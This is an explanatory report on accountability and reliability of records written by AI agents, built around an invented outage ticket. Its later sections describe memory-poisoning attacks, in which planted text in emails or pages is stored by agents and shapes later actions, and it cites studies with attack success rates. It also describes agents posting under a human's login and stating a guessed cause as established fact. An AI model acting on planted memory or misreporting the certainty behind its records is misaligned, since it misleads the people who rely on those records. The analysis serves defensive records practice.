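**An agent posts under an employee's login.** An engineer connects an agent to the ticketing system with her own account, and its notes appear under her name. She is the originator because the account is hers, and readers will assume that she is also the writer. If she asked for a note, read it and posted it, the instrument view is right, and the note is hers just as a letter typed in WordPerfect would be. If the agent posted the note while she slept, the origin shown on the record is wrong. MacNeil's test of identity is whether a record's purported writer did write it. An ISO definition in the UN Archives glossary likewise requires proof that the purported person created or sent the record.

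Medieval seals raised similar concerns. According to MacNeil, a seal's owner could face serious consequences if somebody stole or misused the matrix, the die that made the impression, and would publicly disclaim the matrix if that happened. People replaced their matrices when their title or office changed, and a dead owner's matrix was defaced, destroyed or buried with him. For the same reason, MacNeil accepts the name in an email header as a form of signature only if strict controls govern who gets that name. If an engineer shares her login with an agent, every note under her name becomes less trustworthy, because readers can no longer tell which ones she wrote.

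**An agent has its own service account.** A service account is a login that an organization creates for software. It doesn't give the false impression that a person wrote the note, and that alone makes it better than a borrowed login. Treating the agent as technological context works fairly well here, because the account name can lead to a description of the software. However, the originator has to be a person, and a name like "support-agent-2" does not identify one. The role falls to whoever the company has registered as the account's owner. If that person left last year, or if six agents share the account, the note can be traced to the account but not to anyone who fills the originator's role.

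**The last agent in a chain may only reformat the record.** One agent investigates the outage and writes "probably the certificate". A second condenses this, and a third copies the result into the ticket template and saves it. The system logs the third agent, which had the least to do with the content. Duranti's distinction between a writer and a clerk is useful here, even though none of the three is a person. The company should look for the agent that formed the claim, and it can record that agent's name under a drafting role. But if the third agent drops the word "probably" to fit a field labelled "root cause", it has changed the claim and is no longer acting as a clerk.

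A manager who approves fifty drafts in ten minutes spends an average of twelve seconds on each. Scholars of diplomatics, the study of the form and authenticity of documents, distinguish two kinds of countersignature. One guarantees only that the document has the required elements and went through the proper procedure, while the other declares that the content matches the will of the authority behind it. In twelve seconds the manager can see that the fields are filled in, so her approval can honestly mean the first. If the ticket is marked only "approved", readers will probably take it to mean the second.

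She still answers for the drafts, because the glossary defines a signature as a mark that a person affixes to take responsibility for, approve or validate all or part of a document's content. Whoever set the pace of approvals should answer for them too. Competence requires both authority and capacity, and if capacity includes enough time to read, the company gave her only the authority.

### Who fills each role in ticket 4127

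The instrument view best explains who answers for a record, but the other two views include information that it omits. A workable solution is to reserve the five roles for persons, name the agent on the record as the drafter, and describe the software separately. The roles below assume that the head of support at the invented company switched on automatic ticket closing, and that the agent posts from a service account registered to a platform engineer.

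| Role | Who fills it | What that person or body can answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The company, acting through its support office | Issuing the note at all |
| Writer | The head of support, who let the agent word closing notes | The decision to leave the wording to an agent, though not how the agent arrived at the certificate |
| Originator | The platform engineer who owns the account | Which software posted the note, and with what access |
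| Addressee | The employee who reported the outage | Nothing, but the intended reader shows what the note was for |
| Records creator | The company | Keeping the ticket and the records linked to it |
| Drafter (not a person) | The support agent | Nothing; its name tells readers where the wording came from |

Naming the head of support as the writer is uncomfortable, since they never saw the note. Leaving the role empty would be worse, because nobody would be responsible for the wording. Adding a statement to the ticket that no person checked the cause can address that discomfort.

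The table also shows a mistake in how the company delegated the work. Closing a ticket and declaring the cause of an outage are separate acts, and the head of support probably thought only about the first. Writing the knowledge-base article was a third act. The InterPARES glossary distinguishes retrospective records, which help people remember what was done, from instructive records, which tell people how to do something. Ticket 4127 is retrospective and was meant for one employee who wanted to know that the ordering service was back. The article is instructive and meant for every engineer on duty. It needed its own author, with the authority to tell engineers what to do, but the company had never decided who that was.

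### What to settle before an agent writes

Duranti offers historians eight questions for working out who did what in an old document. The questions include who was competent to carry out the act, who was competent to issue the document, who was competent to word it, and in whose name each person acted. A company can answer the same questions in advance for each kind of record. It might decide that the support office issues closing notes, the engineering manager issues findings about causes, and a named owner issues each runbook.

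The company must then decide how much of this work an agent may do. Under the InterPARES definitions, only a person can have competence, so strictly speaking a company cannot delegate authority to an agent. It can let the agent write the words while a person keeps the authority. This affects who is responsible. A human deputy may take on some of the responsibility along with the task, and Duranti's questions include whether it fell on the deputy or on the person represented. When an agent does the task, all the responsibility stays with the people and the organization behind the agent.

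The head of support, like anyone who gives such permission, should therefore let an agent issue a statement he hasn't read only if he is prepared to answer for it. The time of the restart and the commands the agent ran are good candidates, since software can copy them from logs. The cause of an outage is a poor candidate, at least until the company has measured how often the agent gets it right.

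Finally, the company has to name who is responsible for wrong entries. An office is usually a better choice than an individual, because people leave, and the office needs the power to correct the entry and withdraw the agent's permission. The company can't pass this role to the vendor. Duranti's reply to those who wanted to credit system designers also applies here: the company may have a claim against the firm that built the agent, but the company issued the record.

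## What do records standards, archives and courts require of agent-written records?

A company that has decided who is responsible for its agents' notes still has to follow outside rules. Many organizations follow records standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Public bodies also answer to a national or state archive, and any organization may have to produce its records in court. Most of these rules predate AI agents, and most guidance on AI is written for officials typing questions into a chatbot.

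### The ISO standards

The second edition of ISO 15489-1 (2016), which sets out the general principles of records management, describes authoritative records as having authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. ISO defines authenticity and integrity much as diplomatists do, and adds that readers should be able to identify and trace any authorized addition. A reliable record gives a full and accurate account of the facts it covers, so people can depend on it in later work. A usable record is one that people can find, open and interpret, and that is linked to the activity that produced it.

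ISO's definition of reliability is more demanding than that of diplomatics because it includes the accuracy of the content. The standard also expects a record to be made soon after the event, either by someone with direct knowledge of the facts or by a system that the organization routinely uses for that kind of transaction. The support agent is such a system, but routine use is a good guarantee only for facts the system produces itself, such as the time of the restart, and not for a cause it inferred. It would therefore be sensible to apply the clause separately to each statement in the closing note on ticket 4127, although a lenient auditor might accept the whole note on the ground of routine use alone.

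ISO 23081, which covers metadata for records, models records, the agents involved with them, the business activity, the mandates that govern it, and the relationships among all of these. The term "agent" predates AI agents and normally means a person, workgroup or organization, but ISO's records vocabulary also allows software to count as an agent if it routinely performs records processes. The support agent can therefore have its own entry in the metadata, which the five roles of diplomatics do not allow. Having an entry does not make the software responsible for anything, since the same ticket can also link to the head of support and to the policy that lets the agent close tickets. The company could describe each version of the agent once and link every ticket to the version that wrote it.

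ISO 16175-1:2020 lists functions for any software that manages digital records, including ticketing systems and wikis. The software should capture records with their metadata, prevent unauthorized changes, log what users do, apply retention rules and export records intact. An agent usually writes through an API rather than the on-screen form that staff use. If the form requires evidence for a stated cause but the API accepts a blank, the control misses the agent's entries, which need it most. A company should test these functions with an agent's account as well as a person's.

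These standards may change. A newsletter overview by steffclarke, *ISO Standards for Archives and Records Management*, mentions a working group on revising ISO 15489. The ISO committee responsible for the standards has also started a technical specification on AI, numbered 25280. Part 1 will cover records that AI generates and records associated with its use. *Information and documentation*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 31 March 2026 as the start of work on it. Part 2 will cover the use of AI to manage records, according to ISO's *Information and documentation*. ISO lists both parts as newly registered projects, so for now organizations have to interpret standards that do not mention AI agents.

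### When is an agent's text a US federal record?

US agencies need an approved schedule before they can destroy federal records, so they have to know which documents are records. On 21 August 2026, Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, sent them the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this memorandum, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. The Act covers information that an agency makes or receives in public business and preserves, or should preserve, as evidence of its activities or for the data's value.

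Agencies therefore have to consider whether they used the text in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into their systems, controlled it, or have a legal or business need to keep it. Each of these factors counts towards treating the text as a record. The National Archives does not specify how much each one counts and leaves the decision to each agency.

Two scenarios show how the factors work. In one, an employee preparing a white paper asks an AI platform some exploratory questions and leaves its audit trail on in case she wants to look back. The focus of her assignment then changes, and she never saves the answers in an agency system, shares them or uses them, so they are probably not records. In the other, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform, which does not by itself make the logs records. The security department suspects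 one employee of misusing resources, saves that person's log for a certain period and uses it to investigate. The agency's file plan requires such reports to go into the case file, and the log becomes a federal record.

The memorandum lists five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, writing first drafts, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising documents. In each case a person asks for the text and decides what to do with it. The list does not include an agent that writes directly into an agency's system, although the National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge.

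If the ordering service in ticket 4127 belonged to a federal agency, the ticket's closing note would easily qualify as a federal record. The agent wrote it in the course of official business and saved it in a system the agency controls, and staff later relied on an article derived from it. The memorandum defines "made" as created by agencies, their employees or their contractors. The agent is none of these, but if it is an instrument, as Duranti would argue, then the agency made the note.

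An article that nobody has opened yet is harder to classify. The National Archives considers AI outputs likely records if an agency has saved them in its systems and used them for official business. The agent has already saved the article, but the first use may come months later, during an outage. The employee with the white paper could keep her exploratory answers out of the agency's records by not saving them. When an agent writes the entries, nobody makes that choice for each one, so the agency has to make it beforehand for whole classes of entries. It would be safest to treat everything in a trusted store as a record from the moment it arrives, since the agency has told its staff they may rely on it.

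The agent's memory file is the hardest case. Rough notes that an employee keeps to refresh her memory are not federal records if she does not circulate them and nobody relies on them in a decision. An agency stores agent memory so that agents will act on it later, but it could argue that the memory is like those notes because no official reads it. The memorandum does not address whether reliance by software counts. Excluding it would be odd, because an agency could then keep the basis for its decisions out of its records by leaving the decisions to agents.

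Agencies don't have to keep every record for long. A transitory record is one that an agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for legal or financial obligations, and the agency can destroy it when it is no longer useful. An intermediary record is used to create a later record, and the agency can destroy it once the later one exists. The support agent's working notes would probably be intermediary. If so, the agency could lawfully delete them as soon as the closing note was in the ticket, even if they were the only evidence that nobody had looked at the disk. An agency that wants to check its AI agents' conclusions should identify a business need for such notes and keep them longer.

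The National Archives writes in its memorandum's section on retention schedules that the use of AI "is secondary". This means only that an email written with AI follows the schedule for emails, and a report follows the schedule for reports. It isn't an argument against marking AI-generated text, because the memorandum gives no instruction on marking. Australia's federal archive applies the same retention principle and still asks agencies to mark some AI text.

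### What Australian archives want kept with the text

National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* classifies AI content that a federal agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record. NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and recordkeeping* similarly treats anything recorded in the course of government business as a State record, whether a person, a computer system or AI created it. Australian agencies spend less effort than their US counterparts on deciding whether AI text is a record and more on deciding what to keep with it. The State Records Office of Western Australia published its own advice, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping*, in January 2026.

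| Guidance | Marking | Prompts and inputs |
|---|---|---|
| NSW Government | Metadata confirms that AI generated the record and names the software | Metadata includes the prompts, inputs or algorithms |
| National Archives of Australia | Metadata shows AI-generated status if the agency accepts the text as final without human review | Agencies decide by risk; most prompts for low-value records can go |
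| State Records Office of Western Australia | Documents generated with AI should include a warning or notice | Agencies identify the data sources that the AI used |
| National Archives and Records Administration (US) | No instruction | Prompts are likely records if staff save them in an agency system and circulate them or use them officially |

New South Wales asks for the most. Its example of AI software is Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, where a prompt may be a sentence or two, but an agent's inputs are much longer. For ticket 4127, they would include standing instructions, the employee's complaint, log extracts and whatever the retrieval software added. Some of this may be confidential. Copying it all into every closing note would be impractical, but the agency could store it separately and link to it.

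The federal archive's approach takes fewer resources but depends on predicting which records will be important. On the night of the outage, 4127 was a routine ticket, and its inputs would have looked disposable. They became important when another agent turned the note into instructions. An agency that decides what to keep based on risk should therefore reconsider that decision whenever someone reuses an entry for a new purpose.

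A notice on every document, as in Western Australia, is easy to apply, but readers may start to ignore it once most documents carry one. The federal archive's mark is more informative. For example, if an agency files an AI transcript without review, the title or notes field should show that AI generated it and that the content is unconfirmed. With the same words on ticket 4127, the new engineer would have known that the cause was a guess.

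The National Archives of Australia also has advice that closely fits the invented company. It asks for greater rigor when AI inside a business system makes decisions, or generates final content for staff to act on, with minimal oversight. The agency should document how the system works and how it reached particular decisions, and keep more supporting records the more it relies on the system. If the technology cannot supply that evidence, the agency should analyse whether it is suitable for the task, so poor records can be a reason not to use an agent.

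In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the federal government on technology, announced an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI. The part most relevant to records, *Whole of AI lifecycle*, requires agencies to make a human accountable for what agents decide, even when the agents act autonomously over several steps. Agencies should also define what agents may store in memory and for how long, keep the memory auditable, and set rules for entries that contradict each other. They should protect it against memory poisoning, in which somebody gets an agent to store false or harmful content that influences its later work. Wherever record keeping requires it, they should capture the prompts that agents create, along with inputs and outputs throughout the workflow.

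The accountability provisions are mandatory, while those on memory are only recommended. The reverse seems more useful to an investigator, who can ask the agency who was accountable but cannot recover a memory file that nobody saved. Following some of the advice, such as replacing outdated memory, could destroy evidence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* has agencies remove or repurpose an agent's memory and logs when they retire it. An agency would first have to copy anything that counts as a record into a proper records system.

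The addendum also suggests prompting models to think step by step and keeping the output as an explanation of their decisions. This output can help an investigator see which evidence the agent cited. But it is more text from the same agent, and the support agent would probably have explained fluently why the expired certificate was to blame.

### Business records and machine output in court

Courts decide case by case whether a document may be used as evidence. In US federal courts, the hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court if they are offered to prove that what they assert is true. An engineer's closing note about an outage would be hearsay if the company offered it to prove the cause.

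Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts business records from the rule against hearsay if they meet certain conditions. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of a regular activity and make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness can testify to this or certify it in writing. The judge can still exclude the record if the opponent shows that its source, or the way the business prepared it, makes it untrustworthy.

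The hearsay rule concerns statements by persons, and Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that it probably does not apply to AI. Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which is impossible with an AI process. A party offering machine output must still authenticate it. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result, and Rule 902(13) allows a written certification in place of a live witness.

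Output can meet these authentication rules and still be unreliable. The official note to Rule 902(13) lets an opponent object to certified information on that ground. Archivists also distinguish authenticity from reliability, but Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction by mentioning accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examines federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026 to see what would happen if the rule were removed.

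Ticket 4127 does not fit well into either category. The company could probably prove the time of the restart from the server's own logs. The stated cause is harder to admit as a business record, because no person knew it and the agent only inferred it. If the cause is treated as machine output, the hearsay rule does not apply, but courts normally take that sort of conclusion from an expert.

### The stalled Rule 707

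Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, including when the expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

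On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and revised it for further study. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to notify the other side. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anybody can reproduce or audit the output. A company that kept no record of what its agent had read would struggle on all of these points.

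The committee would have to publish the revised draft for comment again before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on questions including whether the rule is necessary. An undated Law360 article, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a company that offers an agent's note in federal court must follow the existing rules.

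Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes a different solution, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). At present, no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Under Bellin's proposal, AI statements would be admissible only through the existing exceptions for people's statements. The company would probably try the business-records exception for ticket 4127, and would then have to say who had known the cause.

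### Relying on an unmarked entry

Suppose the company sues a contractor that managed its certificates and offers ticket 4127 as proof that an expired certificate caused the outage. The agent wrote the ticket using an engineer's login, so it carries her name, and a custodian certifies it as an ordinary business record. The engineer then testifies that she was asleep when it was written. The company can no longer point to a person with knowledge as the ticket's source, and the contractor has a good argument that the company's records are untrustworthy. The company can try to show that the agent is reliable, but by then the vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model. If nobody can tell which other tickets the agent wrote, the contractor can raise the same doubt about every ticket.

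Although the ticket would still have been false, a mark on it would have given the company's lawyers reason to look for better evidence before relying on it. They might then have learned about the full disk from the server's logs.

The US committee has a separate working draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that a party may have fabricated with generative AI. An opponent would have to present evidence of fabrication, not just allege it, to get an inquiry. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes. It is unclear whether a note that an agent posted under an engineer's name would count as fabricated, but her testimony that she never wrote it would give an opponent some initial evidence.

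Ontario may go further. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee has submitted draft rules to the attorney general, with a revised text due in November. Under the draft, a court that found material to be undisclosed AI-generated content would presume it inadmissible. If a party disclosed the use of AI, the court could require it to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The presumption covers deepfakes, and a judge might hesitate to apply it to a routine ticket not meant to deceive. Even so, a company operating in Ontario has a practical reason to know which of its records agents wrote.

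Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, is particularly concerned about prompts, because the wording of a question can distort the answer. He gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or asking it to compare the employee's lack of productivity. Prompts may also reveal a party's legal strategy, so the draft lets the judge decide whether they must be disclosed. A party that withholds them risks having its evidence excluded. A ticket template with a compulsory "root cause" field can similarly distort an answer, because it requires the agent to enter a cause even when nobody has found one.

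## How do false entries get into shared records and spread?

An agent that has to fill in a "root cause" field can enter a false cause by mistake, and later agents can copy the error as easily as they copy true entries. People outside the organization can also plant text for an agent to store, though this is probably less common than honest mistakes. Planted text spreads in many of the same ways, but its author can word it to get past checks.

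### Errors from editing and summarizing

Counting the errors in a closing note requires knowing what happened. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by testing reversible edits. They gave a language model a real document, asked for a change, and then asked for the opposite change in a fresh session. In one task, the model had to split a non-profit's accounts into files by type of expense and then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content is an error. The test covered 19 models and 52 professional fields, with ten round trips, or 20 edits, for each document.

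Laban and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models edit documents. After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was about 50%. Documents edited by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 97% for similarity to the originals after two edits and 81% after 20. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the text drew attention to them. When the researchers gave four of the models tools for handling files and running code, the final scores fell by another six points on average. However, 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code without loss.

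The newest of these models date from early 2026, and later ones have probably improved. GPT 5.4, for example, finished with a score of 71.5, compared with 60.5 for GPT 5.1. Because the test covers edits to a finished document, it is more relevant to a runbook or wiki page that agents keep revising than to how often a company's support agent will misstate the cause of an outage. A reviewer who checks one revision will probably find little wrong, because most of the damage builds up over many edits.

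Repeated rewording has similar effects. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes experiments in which a text's content drifted further from the original as a chain of models reworded it, mainly by translating it back and forth. Stricter prompts and less randomness in the models' output reduced the drift but did not stop it.

Agents also summarize their own work. When an agent's context window fills up, the software replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions disappear first. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a test in which a coding agent saw ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline, only once. In the run without a separate memory store, 106 of the agent's summaries contained none of the ten facts. Two contained all ten, after one of the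 agent's searches happened to bring the text back, but the next summary omitted them again. In another run, the software supplied the facts again after every compaction. Even then, 85 summaries contained none of them and 53 contained all ten.

An omission can make a record false. Suppose the agent on ticket 4127 had noted early in its session that it had not looked at the disk. Summaries tend to drop qualifications like that one, and without it, readers would take the certificate for a finding.

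*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of compactions if each summary replaces its source, because a stored mistake also influences what the agent retrieves for the next summary. Laban and colleagues' results do not show this acceleration. GPT 5.4 lost almost six points in the first two edits and less than one in the last two. The comparison is loose, because they measured document similarity and the prediction concerns failed tasks. The advice in *What to Keep, What to Forget* to keep the raw text does not depend on the growth rate, because the raw text lets an agent go back for a detail that the summary left out.

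### Agents that copy earlier mistakes

Some agents store their finished tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. This helped when the stored answer was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the mistake. If the system saved the new answer too, the mistake became an example for later tasks.

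One study used three agents to compare four rules for deciding what to store. One agent answers clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
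| Every finished task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Tasks with a correct result | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing for all three agents, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Having a language model approve additions nearly doubled the health-records score, but the driving agent would still have done better with no additions. For the last row, Xiong and colleagues simulated a strict human reviewer by comparing each result with the known correct answer, so a real reviewer would do worse. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the larger models tested also tended to follow stored examples.

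Mistakes become harder to trace when agents store general rules inferred from their past actions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which a faulty rule leads an agent to act wrongly, the system saves a record of what it did, and the agent later infers the same faulty rule from that record. Deleting the original rule does not break the loop, because the record and any rules already inferred from it remain.

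One study tested agents on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science. Agents that kept only raw records of earlier attempts succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average, and agents that kept only inferred rules succeeded in 49.0%. The best design, which succeeded in 59.9%, kept the raw records, wrote guidance for the task at hand when that seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. In a direct comparison, storing the guidance for reuse lowered success in all four settings. On household chores, a weaker model's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% and a stronger model's from 96.0% to 92.7%.

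It is less certain whether faulty rules cause later rules to be faulty. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as suspect if attempts that used it succeeded less often than attempts that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But this is only a correlation, and hard tasks could make both generations of rules look bad.

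A company cannot follow this design fully, because it keeps runbooks so that nobody has to work out a repair from old logs. But it can still keep the logs behind each article and have agents start from those logs when they revise it. An agent that starts from the previous version will treat the expired certificate as established.

### A simple model of spread

The model below is only an illustration with invented inputs. Let p be the chance that a new entry introduces an error of its own. Let r be the share of new entries that derive from an existing entry, and assume that any entry derived from a false one is also false. Let c be the share of false new entries that review corrects.

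If f is the share of false entries in the store, a new entry is false before review with probability p + (1 − p)rf. It either contains a fresh error or has no fresh error but inherits an old one. Review leaves a fraction 1 − c of these false entries in place. In the long run, the share of false entries among new arrivals equals the share already in the store, so

f = (1 − c)(p + (1 − p)rf).

Solving for f gives

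f = (1 − c)p / (1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)r).

Suppose agents make a fresh error in 5% of entries. The table shows the long-run share of false entries for different amounts of copying.

| Share of entries derived from others (r) | No review (c = 0) | Review corrects half (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 11.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 34.5% | 4.4% |

When r is 0.6 and nobody reviews the entries, copying more than doubles the share that are false. Correcting half of the false entries in that case cuts their share by more than two-thirds, because each correction also prevents later copies of the error. A company whose agents mostly rewrite each other's articles therefore gains much more from review than one whose agents write from fresh evidence.

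The share of false entries can take a while to reach its long-run level. If a knowledge base starts with no false entries and agents pick their sources from it at random, the share reaches only about 7% by the time the knowledge base has grown tenfold, again with r at 0.6 and no review. A company that checks its error rate in the first months could easily conclude that it has no problem.

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers catch inherited errors as easily as fresh ones. An inherited error agrees with an article already in the store, so a reviewer who compares the two will find support for it. If review corrects half of the fresh errors and none of the inherited ones, the long-run share is 5.8% instead of 3.5%.

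The model also treats every entry as equally likely to serve as a source. The certificate article matches a common alarm, so agents are likely to retrieve it often, and one such false article can do more harm than a hundred that nobody retrieves. The model also omits that true entries go out of date, which raises the share of false ones, and that an agent that checks an article against the logs may correct an error instead of copying it. None of the experiments above measures p or r for a company's tickets. A company would have to estimate them from its own records, for example by checking a random sample of closing notes against logs and finding which articles cite other articles.

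### How planted text enters an agent's memory

Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful text in an agent's memory. An attacker can do this without access to the memory store, by putting the text in a web page, email or document that the agent reads during ordinary work. Once stored, an instruction can affect later tasks without the agent having to read the original source again.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four routes into an agent's long-term memory.

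| Route | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to save something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit a general rule about what to save | The model's reading of the rule |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarizing prompt and the model |
| Experience turned into procedure | A completed task, a recovery from an error or a user's correction | The model's judgment that the steps are reusable |

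An agent may save information because it is explicitly asked to or because a standing policy covers it. Both routes have legitimate uses, but both can let in false entries. A user relies on explicit instruction when she asks an agent to remember her preferences, but a document from outside can contain the same kind of request. Standing policies are often vague, such as a rule to save anything important, and a false statement about company procedure may fit such a rule as well as a true one, without looking like an instruction.

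False entries can do the most damage in procedures, because agents follow procedures step by step. Some agents also revise their own procedures and treat every step that ran without an error message as confirmed. Unintentional errors can get into procedures too, as when the knowledge agent turned the recovery after ticket 4127 into instructions.

### Why the source gets lost

A language model reads everything in its context window, such as the user's request, a web page and an old memory entry, as one run of text. Dash and colleagues point out that the model cannot reliably tell which statement came from where. Prompts for compaction, which ask the model to summarize its context, typically do not ask it to keep trusted and untrusted material apart. The software then usually stores the resulting summary without further checks, and has no robust way to track where each entry came from.

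In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored memories give claims more authority than their sources allow. They used 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim in both halves of each pair. The user stated the claim directly in one conversation. In the other, it came from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it. They ran the pairs through 49 combinations of memory-writing method and language model. In 48 of them, the stored memory gave at least some of the unadopted claims too much authority. For example, an assistant's suggestion might be recorded as the user's decision. The remaining combination avoided the mistake only because it stored none of the unadopted claims.

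On average, the systems kept 26.0% of the unadopted claims and gave 17.8% too much authority, or about two-thirds of those they kept. This could happen even when a claim was true. For example, a calendar may correctly show that Tuesday is free, but that doesn't mean the user has decided to meet then.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarizing a text can help an attacker. The summary can leave out the text's untrusted origin and openly malicious wording but keep the part that prompts a later action, so anyone who inspects the stored entry sees an ordinary note.

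Agents that read such notes seldom question them. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports tests in which harmful content was already in the agent's memory. Most models rarely examined it as carefully as new input from outside, although Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it much better than the others. There is some evidence that agents do better when they know that a summary has replaced their notes. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), the software announced every compaction, and coding agents marked some of their earlier claims as needing verification. But this caution can be misplaced. One agent retrieved only part of its earlier work and wrongly concluded that it had never verified something.

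### How often planted text takes effect

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. The attack success rate averaged 50.46%. It measures how often the planted instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in the agent's memory, whether or not it ever had any effect. The retrieval success rate, which is the share of those stored instructions that influenced the agent's response in a later session, averaged 41.05%.

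The two agents behind these averages also differed greatly. OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 34.25% of cases, and 17.40% of the stored instructions had a later effect. The figures for HERMES were 66.67% and 64.70%. Overall, planted text changed later behavior in about 5% of cases for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the results.

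Both agents ran on the same language model, so the gap comes from the design of their memory. HERMES saves material more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. HERMES's features make it convenient for long projects but also easier to poison. The exact rates may not carry over to other models, since only one was tested. In some tests, the experimenters also supplied the planted text as labelled outside data, which is simpler than what an agent meets in practice.

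Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text for longer in *MemoryDojo*. They built 155 sequences of simulated tasks, such as office work, banking and travel planning. In each sequence, the agent came across one planted text, normally in its first task, and then carried on with ordinary work. The researchers compared five memory systems.

In the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, four of the systems stored some version of the text at least 97% of the time, and the fifth did so 61% of the time. Depending on the system, the text came back in 33% to 90% of later tasks and changed the agent's behavior at least once in 15% to 46% of the sequences. The second range rose to 30% to 71% when the researchers tuned the wording to each memory system. Systems that store nearly everything can therefore differ greatly in what happens to the text afterwards. Graphiti, for instance,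 often kept the text in full but returned only short extracted facts, which sometimes left the text out.

Yang and colleagues also measured how the text spread. Before any tuning, between 18% and 40% of the tasks in which it reappeared involved entries that the agent had written or rewritten since the original one. The software left retrieved memories out of the text it saved after each task, so the planted content could enter a new entry only through the agent's own words and actions. A system that also saves retrieved passages would probably spread it faster. Finding the original entry may not be enough for a company, because later entries may also carry the planted content.

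The effect was weaker in another 31 sequences, where the agent started with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation already in memory. All five systems retrieved the planted text less often, and it influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks in any of them. In Letta, it influenced none. But because each sequence was long, even a low rate per task meant that the planted text changed behavior at least once in 45% of the sequences for Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate.

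### From one agent's memory to a shared store

Dash and colleagues excluded memory that several users share, so a company can't apply their rates to its wiki or ticketing system. Their account of the four routes should still apply to these records, because none of the routes depends on how many people use the store. The loss of provenance should carry over too, because an agent that cannot tell a supplier's email from its user's instruction will have the same difficulty when it writes to a shared page.

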